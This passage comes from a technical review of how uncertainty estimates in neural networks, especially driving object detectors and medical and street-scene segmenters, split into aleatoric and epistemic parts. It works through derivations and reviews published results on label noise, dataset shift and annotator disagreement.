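where $R$ is the mean squared residual, the average squared gap between label and prediction. The derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $-R/(2\sigma^4)+1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is zero when $\sigma^2=R$. Replacing $y$ by $f+\varepsilon$ gives

$$R=\mathrm{E}\big[(\varepsilon+f-\mu)^2\big]=s^2+(f-\mu)^2$$

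because the cross term, $2(f-\mu)\,\mathrm{E}[\varepsilon]$, is zero. The best learned variance is therefore the noise variance plus the square of the network's systematic error, or bias.

Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so the noise variance is 0.04 square metres, and the network places these cars 0.3 metres too far away. The learned variance tends towards 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 square metres, more than three times the noise variance. A network with no such offset would output the same variance if its labels had a standard deviation of 0.36 metres. More or better training could remove the offset in the first case but could not reduce the label noise in the second.

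Correcting the network's mean would lower the loss further, so the bias remains where something prevents the correction, such as too few examples, too small a network, or regularization (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). The derivation also applies to errors on the training data, so if a network memorizes its labels, its residuals are tiny and its learned variance can fall below the true noise.

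An ensemble doesn't fix this. If every member places the cars 0.3 metres too far away, the aleatoric estimate is 0.13 and the epistemic estimate is zero, so the split treats the whole model error as noise. If half the members place the cars 0.3 metres too far away and the other half 0.3 metres too near, each still learns a variance of 0.13, but the variance of their means is 0.09, so the same error appears in both estimates. The total is 0.22, although the averaged prediction is exactly right and only the noise of 0.04 remains. Both estimates can therefore rise together without any change in the noise.

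Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated the shared-error case with a deep ensemble on an artificial problem with a single input. The function oscillates sharply with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is smooth with large noise on the right. Regularization kept the networks from learning the oscillations. The ensemble treated this shared error as noise, so on the left its aleatoric estimate was far too high while its epistemic estimate stayed low. They found the same problem on a real regression dataset and with other methods, though not on perception tasks. They advise checking for systematic error separately on held-out data and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty.

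In *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2018), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues trained a lidar network to predict a variance for each car's heading. Most cars in the KITTI dataset point at about 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to the recording car. The average variance grew with the angle between the predicted heading and the nearest of these four directions, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because it uses averages, which smooth out the differences between individual cars. Feng and colleagues suspected that the variance grew because the network had too few cars at other angles to learn from.

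If they are right, the cause is a gap in the training data, and that gap affects a number they define as observation noise. A worse sensor view seems unlikely to be the cause, because the lidar usually captures two sides of a car at an oblique angle. The input map's square grid may make oblique edges harder to represent, but that would be a limitation of the model's design, not of the lidar.

Detector builders still liked learned variances because they could improve accuracy. In the same study, adding them raised the average precision for 3D boxes, a standard accuracy score, by up to nearly 9 points on the validation data and took 2 extra milliseconds per frame. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues attribute the gain to the loss giving less weight to noisy examples, though it would also give less weight to examples the network fits badly, such as cars with rare headings.

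### Uncertain box labels

The $y$ in the derivation is a label, and a label can be uncertain even when the lidar measures every point perfectly. A person who draws a box around a car usually has points on only one or two of its sides and must guess where the others are. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates how uncertain such boxes are by treating the lidar points as noisy samples from the surface of a box and calculating which other boxes would fit the points about as well as the annotator's.

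Their simplest example has three points on two edges of a rectangle, with point noise of 0.2 metres. The standard deviation is about 0.1 metres for the two edges with points and about 0.3 metres for the two without. On real data, the uncertainty grew from the nearest corner of a car to the farthest, and it was larger for cars that were distant or had few points. These results cover roughly 30,000 objects in KITTI and more than 150,000 in the Waymo dataset, a much broader base than the corners illustrated in 2018, but they describe the labels and not a network's estimates. *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2020), an earlier version of the method, reports that detection networks show the same L-shaped pattern, with low uncertainty along the two visible sides. A detector's variance could therefore follow occlusion simply because its training labels are less reliable for the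 occluded parts of a car.

Feng, Wang and colleagues estimated the point noise from the data instead of assuming it, and got 0.2 metres for KITTI and 0.3 metres for Waymo. They note that these estimates include both the lidar's measurement error and the mismatch between a box and the curved body of a car. A different kind of label might remove the part that comes from describing cars as boxes, but a better lidar would not.

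Their method infers the uncertainty without measuring it and assumes that the annotators' boxes are right on average. Feng and colleagues point out in their review that KITTI and Waymo contain no record of annotator disagreement. Two papers from 2026 offer other checks. One of them, *Drones as Annotators*, used a reference vehicle of known size and accurately recorded position, and reports an average position error of 0.24 metres and a heading error of 1.2 degrees for manual labels. One vehicle is a small sample, but the position error is close to the scatter assumed in the example above.

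*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contradicts the assumption that annotated boxes are right on average, at least for the datasets it examined. A lidar scans its surroundings in sequence, so a moving car changes position while different parts of it are being recorded. Annotations that didn't account for this were off by up to 2.5 metres in Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method usually improves on the previous best.

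The effect of such errors on a learned variance depends on whether the network can predict them. If every label were shifted by the same amount, the network would learn the shift and the variance would not grow. If the shift depended on speed, the variance would grow, because a single scan contains little information about speed and the shift would look like random scatter. Labels can therefore be wrong even when the variance is low, and high variance may come from a fixable problem in the annotation procedure.

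### What trained variances follow in practice

The derivation describes the best possible variance, which real training may not reach. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, trained a camera detector with learned variances on KITTI and BDD100K. About 68% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but 99% did. The variances were too large even compared with the actual squared errors. They were also lower on validation images than on training images, although the errors were higher. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest that this happens because the detector has to minimize several losses at once and the training data is unevenly distributed. *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task* (2018) had already found uncalibrated box uncertainties misleading.

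The size of the predicted standard deviations is fairly easy to correct. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used validation images to fit a curve that converts each predicted standard deviation into a typical actual error, with separate curves for each class and box coordinate. This cut the calibration error from 0.384 to 0.025 on KITTI and from 0.323 to 0.017 on BDD100K. But they fitted the curve to the whole error, including bias, so the calibrated variance is a better guide to how far off a box may be but doesn't show the cause of the error.

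They also found that the estimated variance was higher for occluded objects, for objects that take up little of the image, and for image crops that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure. The last result comes closest to directly supporting the sensor-noise interpretation. On BDD100K, the pattern for occlusion was weak when all classes were included, because traffic lights and signs were mostly in full view but had about twice the average estimate of other classes. Without those two classes, the average estimate was 34% lower for visible objects than for occluded ones. Since lights and signs are also small, object class may explain part of the pattern for size.

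Unlike Feng and colleagues in their 2018 lidar study, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate was related to accuracy. It was higher for badly placed boxes and for false detections, the "ghosts" that Feng and colleagues had used as examples of high epistemic uncertainty. The two studies used different sensors and networks, so each result may be correct for its own detector. The later result is closer to what we would expect from the loss.

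In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested whether these variances are useful for setting safety margins around a box. Conformal prediction uses errors on a calibration set to choose a margin wide enough for a required share of new cases. They compared the plain version, which gives every box the same margin in pixels, with one that makes the margin proportional to the learned standard deviation. They used detectors trained on KITTI and on BDD100K, and applied the BDD100K detector to CODA, a driving dataset it had not been trained on.

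The scaled margins fitted better in all three tests. The average overlap between the widened box and the true one rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on KITTI, from 43.2% to 46.2% on BDD100K and from 44.8% to 50.6% on CODA. The share of objects fully inside their margins fell by two or three percentage points, to between 70% and 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%. So the learned variance helps identify which boxes are likely to be wrong, even on a new dataset. The CODA test is weaker evidence about the variance's absolute size on that dataset, because Ries and colleagues used 80% of the CODA predictions to set the margins for the rest.

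They define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise in the data. Yet on CODA the margins compensated for a smaller share of badly placed boxes, and they concluded that the quality of the estimate is tied to how well the detector generalizes. Some of that drop could come from the detector's poorer predictions on CODA rather than from errors in the variances. If the conclusion holds, however, the estimate, unlike camera noise, depends on which streets the detector was trained on.

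## Object detectors on unfamiliar data: whether the epistemic estimate rises

Under the common interpretation of epistemic uncertainty, a detector's estimate of it should be higher on streets unlike those in its training data. Researchers can test this by training a detector on one driving dataset, running it on another, and comparing how much the dropout runs or ensemble members disagree on the two datasets. Few detector studies have made exactly this comparison, though several have made similar ones.

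### Three driving datasets

The review by Feng and colleagues also compares eight ways of adding uncertainty to RetinaNet, a camera detector that newer designs have since overtaken. They trained every version on 70,000 frames from BDD100K, which covers North American roads in varied weather, by day and by night. They tested on BDD100K's validation images, 7,481 frames from KITTI (Europe) and 5,000 frames from the Lyft dataset (Palo Alto, California). The KITTI and Lyft frames all show clear weather in daylight. The dropout versions used 10 runs, and the ensembles had five members.

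The table shows five of the versions. Accuracy is mean average precision (out of 100) for cars and people, the two classes that all three datasets define the same way. The box score is the negative log-likelihood on BDD100K for all seven classes. Lower is better, and the score rises quickly when the true box lies far outside the predicted spread.

| Version | Accuracy, BDD100K | Accuracy, KITTI | Accuracy, Lyft | Box score, BDD100K | Frames per second |
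|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added uncertainty | 40.6 | 37.1 | 5.3 | none | 22.0 |
| Learned variance | 41.1 | 39.2 | 6.0 | 15.27 | 15.0 |
| Learned variance and dropout | 40.4 | 38.9 | 6.0 | 15.36 | 2.6 |
| Learned variance and ensemble | 41.9 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 15.24 | 6.1 |
| Dropout only | 40.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 2,807 | 2.5 |

Adding an ensemble to the learned variance barely changed the box score, and adding dropout made it slightly worse. Under dataset shift, ensembles again did about as well as a single network with a learned variance, while the dropout versions did worse on likelihood, on calibration and at separating correct detections from false ones. Feng and colleagues concluded that the epistemic methods did not improve the uncertainty enough to justify the computation they require.

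In the last row, the box uncertainty came only from disagreement between runs. A score in the thousands suggests that the runs agreed far more closely than their errors warranted. The procedure may be partly at fault, because it calculated the variance from only a few overlapping boxes per object.

Feng and colleagues attribute the small gain from ensembles to the size of the training set. Following Kendall and Gal, they argue that little epistemic uncertainty remains after training on 70,000 frames. That may be true for BDD100K's own validation images, but it's hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 6 on Lyft. Training on Lyft images would presumably have raised that accuracy, and uncertainty that more training data can remove is epistemic by definition.

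Some of the fall has other causes. The Lyft dataset has only 3D boxes, so Feng and colleagues projected them onto the images, whereas BDD100K's boxes were drawn directly on the images. Projected boxes tend to be looser, which can make a good detection count as a miss. The Lyft images are also badly overexposed, with about 60% of their pixels almost white. On KITTI, which comes from another continent, the detector lost only two or three points. Lyft was therefore probably unfamiliar more because of its camera than its streets. Overexposure also removes information from an image, which would be a reason for the aleatoric estimate to rise.

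*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives one reason a network can fail on unfamiliar images while its epistemic uncertainty is low. As training data accumulates, the posterior narrows until little uncertainty about the weights remains. Epistemic uncertainty then becomes small on every input, including unfamiliar ones. The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it concerns which label is right, not whether the image resembles the training data.

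The argument holds for a model whose weights the data can determine. It is less clear for neural networks, because two networks could give the same outputs on every BDD100K frame and different outputs on an overexposed frame. More BDD100K data would then not reduce their disagreement on Lyft, and that disagreement could still serve as a warning.

The comparison didn't measure whether disagreement was higher on Lyft, so it can't show whether the epistemic estimate rises. Its likelihood scores cover only detections that overlapped a labelled object by more than 70%, which excludes cars that the detector missed or placed badly. Feng and colleagues suspect that this is why the box scores hardly changed under shift. The scores also depend on the whole predicted distribution, including the learned variance, so they could fail to reveal a useful rise in disagreement.

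Later detector studies often also leave out whether the epistemic estimate rises on unfamiliar data. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) gets several complete sets of detections from a single run of a newer type of detector by giving its last stage several groups of learned starting points. Combined with dropout, the method beat deep ensembles on several measures with a fraction of the computation. It was tested on street scenes with artificial fog, but the tests scored detection quality and calibration, not whether the groups disagreed more in the fog. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) cites an earlier image-classification benchmark in which ensembles did slightly better than other methods, but no method's uncertainty rose by a reasonable amount under artificial shifts.

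### Paintings, sketches and tattoos

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (April 2026) measured how uncertainty changed when the test images differed from the training images. They trained three detectors on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, and tested them on COCO-O, which shows such objects in bad weather and as paintings, handmade items, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Besides Monte Carlo dropout, they tried switching off patches of the network's internal image maps and skipping whole blocks of layers. All three techniques gave similar trends in uncertainty. The table shows the results for dropout.

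| Detector | Accuracy: COCO | Bad weather | Tattoos | Entropy: COCO | Bad weather | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 0.796 | 1.101 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 41.3 | 15.6 | 0.00920 | 0.01005 | 0.01121 |
| RT-DETRx | 44.9 | 39.3 | 13.7 | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.1247 |

Entropy almost doubled from the ordinary photographs to the tattoos for Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. It rose by only 22% for YOLOv8x and 33% for RT-DETRx, which predict all their boxes in one stage, although both lost more than two thirds of their accuracy. In bad weather, the shift most relevant to driving, RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its accuracy while its entropy rose by less than 1%.

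Müller and colleagues take their Faster R-CNN result as evidence that the detector can express epistemic uncertainty well. But they averaged the class probabilities over all runs before taking the entropy, which gives the total uncertainty. An ambiguous image of a familiar kind can also raise this entropy, as Shoeb and colleagues point out. The study therefore shows that total uncertainty rose under shift, but not how much of the rise came from disagreement between runs.

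The entropies of the three detectors are also on different scales. Faster R-CNN spreads one probability distribution over all classes. The other two give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and Müller and colleagues average the 80 resulting entropies. If a detector gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each and the rest zero, the first formula gives 1 bit and the second gives 2/80, or 0.025. The tiny values for YOLOv8x are therefore not evidence of extreme confidence. The percentage changes are easier to compare, but they also depend on the formula.

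The detectors also discard boxes below a confidence threshold, which lay between 0.15 and 0.5 in the best configurations. If an object in a sketch is so unclear that its box falls below the threshold, the box drops out of the average instead of raising it. This may hide part of the rise, especially for detectors with a high threshold. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold affects their results and call for tests that don't need a threshold.

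Even for Faster R-CNN, entropy did not follow accuracy closely. Accuracy was lower on sketches than on handmade items (5.9 against 10.2), but entropy was also lower (1.310 against 1.505).

### Networks that are wrong together

Suppose five networks see a motorized tricycle for the first time and each gives "car" a probability of 0.95. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.199 nats. The average entropy of the five predictions is also 0.199, so the epistemic estimate is exactly zero, and the total uncertainty is also too low to indicate that the object is unfamiliar.

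A short piece of algebra shows what disagreement leaves out. For a true distance $y$ and the predictions $\mu_m$ of $M$ networks with average $\bar\mu$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual networks. The last term is the epistemic estimate, which equals the error that averaging removes. The averaged prediction still has an error of $(\bar\mu-y)^2$, which is a separate term. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) give the equivalent formula for classification in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* A car acts on the averaged prediction, so disagreement among the networks is a useful warning only if the two terms tend to rise together.

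Epistemic estimates often rise on unfamiliar data, but they are not guaranteed to, because the members of a deep ensemble learn from the same images and labels. If every three-wheeled shape in the training set belongs to a partly hidden car, all the networks can learn that such shapes are always cars, and so agree when they misclassify a real three-wheeled vehicle.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement responds to shift independently of the individual networks' uncertainty. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and ran them on newly collected images of the same classes and on artificially corrupted ones. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as expected, but so was the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which is a form of aleatoric estimate. When they compared familiar and shifted images with the same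 average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly equal too. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

In these tests, the epistemic estimate added almost no information about shift beyond the aleatoric estimate. This is a more serious problem for the common reading than a weak rise would be, because estimates that rise together can't be used to choose between remedies. But all the shifted images showed known classes, so the result may not extend to new kinds of object.

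*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 2026), a robotics study, found that the epistemic estimate fell when it should have risen. The study tested a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after the robot's next movement, using a simulation in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block across a floor. The epistemic estimate was the disagreement among three separately trained predictors that shared one fixed image-processing network. Partway through each of 200 runs, Khan and Šiljak changed the simulated world and compared the outcome with an otherwise identical run without the change.

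When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.79, but disagreement fell to 0.77 of its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any other change to the environment.

Khan and Šiljak traced this to which information the predictors had learned to use. Each received the last three frames, which were enough to infer how the block was sliding. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all signs of movement, yet the error hardly changed. The floor had always been the same in training, so the predictors did not need to learn to use the block's movement, and none of the three responded to the new floor. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble wouldn't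 help as long as every member fails to use the same evidence, but they have not tested this.

The study covers one simulated task, and its predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. Their disagreement did prove useful under normal conditions, where it ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, and identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Good results on familiar data are therefore weak evidence that disagreement will rise on unfamiliar data.

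### Larger networks

Fellaji and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate tends to shrink as networks grow, and most detectors in current use are larger than those in the early studies. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles and dropout networks on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and used the other three as unfamiliar inputs. They did the same with handwritten digits. Their largest network had 41 million weights, ten times as many as the smallest. As size increased, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%.

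Part of this drop follows from the entropy split itself. If four of five networks in a two-class problem are completely certain of "car" and the fifth gives it 99%, the total entropy is 0.0144 nats. The aleatoric estimate is 0.0112 and the epistemic estimate is 0.0032, or 22% of the total. Christensen and colleagues prove that this is the largest epistemic share that five predictions over two classes can have at that total. The maximum share falls as the predictions become more confident, so confident networks have a small epistemic share regardless of what they have learned. Adding networks to the ensemble raises the maximum but requires more computation. Christensen and colleagues regard this effect as one of several causes of the drop.

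A smaller estimate can still rank images well. In the same experiments, larger networks were better at detecting the unfamiliar classes, although the aleatoric estimate often detected them better than the epistemic estimate did. Kirsch found a case where ranking also got worse. He sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's averaged prediction as a single ensemble member. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly fell. The individual networks stayed the same, so averaging had hidden the disagreement within the groups.

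Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large vision networks into smaller parts, which fits his idea that wide networks average internally. An engineer who upgrades to a larger network would have to reset the warning threshold.

### Where disagreement does give a warning

Epistemic estimates have worked in several tests. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024), a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was high on most of the unfamiliar objects in the lidar maps, although someone still had to choose a threshold to separate them from other uncertain points. Good results are also common on small images. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025), for example, uses one network to imitate an ensemble and tell handwritten digits from pictures of clothing.

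In one successful case, the epistemic estimate came from a small model added to a detector. *Bayesian Confidence Calibration for Epistemic Uncertainty Modelling* (2021) uses this model to correct the detector's confidence according to the position and size of each box, and to estimate how uncertain the correction is. The detector and the correction were both fitted to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which most objects are near the middle of the image. On the more varied COCO photographs, the uncertainty interval was wide for boxes unlike those in Cityscapes. The later *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found that the epistemic estimate was higher on average on COCO, and that it rose as the confidence values became less reliable.

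The common reading predicts this behaviour, but the correction model has only a handful of inputs, as did the artificial problems on which Depeweg and colleagues succeeded. With so few inputs, it is easy to tell which combinations the training data didn't cover. The model would also miss a strange object whose box has an ordinary size and position.

Another approach is to make the ensemble members differ on purpose. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021), each member turns the image into a different intermediate form and makes its prediction from that. A distortion that ruins one form may leave another usable, so the members are less likely to fail in the same way. The paper tested 11 kinds of distortion absent from training, each at five strengths, and found that the epistemic estimate was high when predictions were poor. The test used averages over groups of 64 images, so it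 gives little evidence of whether the estimate can warn of a poor prediction on a single image.

The usefulness of epistemic estimates also depends on how far the new data lies from the old. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) tested road segmentation in London, the New Forest and Scotland, on scenes ranging from dense city streets to off-road tracks. Epistemic methods, including the mutual information of a ten-member ensemble, were better at finding segmentation errors under moderate shift and deteriorated under large shift. If that pattern is general, ensemble disagreement becomes a less reliable sign of error as the surroundings become less familiar.

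Williams and colleagues also doubt that all errors under shift are epistemic. One of their images shows a horse on the road. A network with no horse class can't label it correctly whatever its weights, so they count this uncertainty as aleatoric. In their view, uncertainty is epistemic when a known class looks unfamiliar, because more varied labelled images would help. Their method avoids the distinction by measuring how far each pixel's internal features lie from those typical of each known class. It beat the alternatives by up to 10.7% in AUROC on the hardest of the three settings, but its training requires unlabelled images from the new surroundings, which an engineer can collect only after learning where the vehicle will go.

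## Segmentation with several annotators and a known shift

The detector studies compared familiar with unfamiliar data but had no independent record of how ambiguous each image was. Kahl and colleagues' study, which also criticized the 2017 evaluation, combined labels from several annotators with a deliberate dataset shift.

They split the common reading into four questions by asking whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates each capture ambiguity and whether each captures shift. An estimate that responds to its own cause therefore still fails if it also responds to the other.

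### Measuring ambiguity and shift

*Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations* (Hu, Worrall and colleagues, 2019) defines the aleatoric uncertainty of a pixel as the variance of the annotators' labels. If a share $p$ of the annotators include the pixel in the object, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With four annotators, it is 0 when they all agree, 0.1875 when they split three to one and 0.25 when they split two to two.

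Kahl and colleagues used this variance as their reference and compared it with each estimate by normalized cross-correlation:

$$\text{NCC}=\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu_a)(b_i-\mu_b)$$

Here $a_i$ is the reference at pixel $i$, $b_i$ is the estimate there, $n$ is the number of pixels, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each map. The formula is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. It ignores scale, so an estimate ten times too small gets the same score as one of the right size. Hu and colleagues chose it for this property because, on their images, the method of Kendall and Gal put the uncertainty in plausible places but tended to make it too small. A high correlation therefore means only that the estimate is high in the right places.

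For shift, Kahl and colleagues used AUROC.

### Shapes, lungs and streets

The first dataset consists of artificial 3D images of spheres. Some spheres have blurred edges, which three simulated annotators outline differently. The smallest outline is a tenth the size of the largest, and the third lies halfway between them. The shifted images contain cubes, spheres of an unfamiliar grey, or spheres partly outside the frame.

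The second dataset, LIDC-IDRI, contains CT scans in which radiologists outlined lung nodules (small lumps of tissue). Kahl and colleagues kept the 901 nodules that had outlines from four radiologists. They created one shift by training on solid and partly solid nodules and testing on non-solid ones, and another by training on benign nodules and testing on malignant ones. They avoided a shift based on how sharp a nodule's margin looks because it would also have changed the ambiguity. On the non-solid nodules, the Dice score, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.61.

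For street scenes, Kahl and colleagues trained on GTA5, a set of images from a video game, and used the real streets of Cityscapes as the shift. These images have only one set of labels, so they added ambiguity to five classes. For example, they changed "road" to a duplicate class, "road 2", with a probability of one third. A network can't predict which label will be used, so its best output is two thirds for "road" and one third for "road 2", which gives an entropy of 0.637 nats at every road pixel.

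Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, call this a poor simulation because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce the ambiguity perfectly. The renaming also doesn't depend on what the camera recorded, so a road in full sunlight is as ambiguous as one in fog. The street test shows whether an estimate detects random labels, which is different from detecting missing information.

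### Where the annotators disagree

Kahl and colleagues summarized their measurements like this:

| Question | Shapes | Lungs | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aleatoric estimate capture ambiguity? | yes | partly | partly |
| Does the epistemic estimate capture ambiguity? | no | often yes | no |
| Does the epistemic estimate capture shift? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the aleatoric estimate capture shift? | depends on the ambiguity in the data | partly | mostly not |

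The next table gives correlations with real or simulated annotator disagreement on familiar images. The stochastic segmentation network in the last two rows learns to output many complete, plausible segmentations of the same image. These are meant to vary as annotators' segmentations do, so Kahl and colleagues swapped the usual roles of the two measures for this network, using mutual information as the aleatoric estimate and average entropy as the epistemic one.

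| Method | Estimate | Shapes | Lungs (texture split) | Lungs (malignancy split) | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Aleatoric | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Deep ensemble | Epistemic | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Aleatoric | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.23 |
| Stochastic network | Aleatoric | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
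| Stochastic network | Epistemic | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

On the artificial shapes, the aleatoric estimate clearly tracked the simulated disagreement better. The "no" in the summary is too strong, though, because the epistemic estimate also correlated with the disagreement, at about 0.5, and at 0.80 for the stochastic network.

On the lung scans, the gap nearly disappeared, and for the stochastic network it reversed. The radiologists disagreed mainly in a narrow band along the border of each nodule, and networks whose predicted borders differ slightly will also differ in that band. Any map that highlights edges would therefore match the radiologists' disagreement fairly well, whatever caused the highlights. The maps for individual nodules suggest that the aleatoric estimate did slightly better where the disagreement extended beyond a thin rim, but only on familiar nodules.

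The result was clearer for the street labels, which were ambiguous over wide areas. When all the networks have learned the same two-to-one split for the road, their predictions agree there, so the epistemic estimate is low exactly where the labels are random. The aleatoric estimate also did poorly, except in the stochastic network, because it emphasized the borders of objects. An ordinary single network reached 0.51 when Kahl and colleagues measured uncertainty as one minus its highest probability at each pixel. Each member of the ensemble is such a network, so much of the ensemble's low score must come from the entropy formula rather than from anything the networks failed to learn.

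### From pixel maps to a warning about an image

A warning usually concerns a whole image, so Kahl and colleagues tried three ways of combining the pixel estimates into one number. The image score adds up the estimates for all pixels. The patch score slides a window ten pixels wide over the map and keeps the highest sum. The threshold score averages only the estimates above a cut-off. On the lung images, the image score largely reflected nodule size, so they used it only for the street images.

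The table gives the deep ensemble's AUROC for detecting shift. The last two columns use the threshold score for shapes and lungs, and the image score for streets.

| Test | Aleatoric, patch | Epistemic, patch | Aleatoric, other score | Epistemic, other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, no blur anywhere | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Shapes, blur in training only | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
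| Shapes, blur in training and in familiar test images | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Lungs, non-solid nodules | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Lungs, malignant nodules | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Streets, game to real | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The ensemble's epistemic estimate was never worse than its aleatoric estimate and was usually much better. This is the best support so far for the common reading. The result doesn't extend to every method. The epistemic estimate from Monte Carlo dropout was close to chance on the streets, at 0.46 for the patch score and 0.51 for the image score, where the aleatoric estimate reached 0.68.

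The first three rows show how the advantage depends on ambiguity. Without blur, the two estimates detected strange shapes almost equally well by patch score. Kahl and colleagues suggest that a network trained without ambiguous examples may have no real aleatoric estimate, so that every measure acts as an epistemic one. The aleatoric estimate would still be high for a perfectly sharp cube.

The aleatoric estimate's AUROC drops from 0.83 in the row above, where the familiar test images are sharp, to 0.44 when they include blurred spheres. The estimate still responds to shift, but the blurred spheres also have high aleatoric estimates, higher than those of many shifted shapes. The AUROC can therefore be near chance despite a good deal of entanglement, depending on which familiar images are in the comparison.

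The street results have a related problem. Kahl and colleagues answer "mostly not" for the aleatoric estimate because it didn't consistently beat chance. But an estimate that ignores shift should have an AUROC of about 0.5, and the patch score had an AUROC of 0.29, which means real streets usually had a lower aleatoric estimate than game streets. By image score, computed from the same pixel maps, real streets usually had a higher one.

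Two of the lung figures also call for caution. The result for non-solid nodules comes from only 62 cases, 20 of them shifted. For malignant nodules, the patch score worked equally well with either estimate, perhaps because malignant nodules tend to be larger and fill more of the window, in which case the test partly measured size.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) studied this scoring step on ten shifts, including the two lung shifts and the change from game to real streets. The plain average over all pixels, which is the usual choice, came close to random guessing in six of the ten. It can give a small, intense spot and a faint haze the same score. In a map of 100 by 100 pixels, a 10-by-10 spot of 0.5 has the same average as a haze of 0.005 everywhere. The threshold score, which averages only the pixels above a cut-off, can fall when every pixel becomes more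 uncertain. With a cut-off of 0.7, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 score 0.9, because only the first counts. Adding 0.1 to both brings the second pixel above the cut-off and lowers the score to 0.875.

No method was best on all ten. Averages taken separately over the pixels of each predicted class, excluding the background, were among the strongest, as was a statistical model that combined several scores and flagged unusual combinations. On the real street images, the texture of the uncertainty map, which was blurrier than on game images, was the most useful sign. Christensen and colleagues also found that the choice of method mattered a lot for lung nodules, where dividing by the length of the predicted border worked best, and much less for their other two datasets.

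How well an epistemic estimate is judged to perform can therefore depend on a step that appears in neither uncertainty formula. The data and the network matter too. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) varied the dataset, network design and uncertainty measure on driving scenes, and found such different results that they warn against expecting a method that works in one setting to work in another.

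### The same test with other methods

Christensen and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 combinations of an aleatoric method and an epistemic method. They used three medical datasets with four or five expert outlines per image: lung nodules, tumours behind the nose, and the optic disc at the back of the eye. For most combinations and tasks, the estimate that theory favours did better than the alternative, and ensembles of ordinary networks did best overall.

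If the two estimates were separate, shift detection would depend only on the epistemic method. This was roughly true of the ensembles. For the other epistemic methods, detection also depended on which aleatoric method Christensen and colleagues paired them with. The epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimate in every combination that had an epistemic part.

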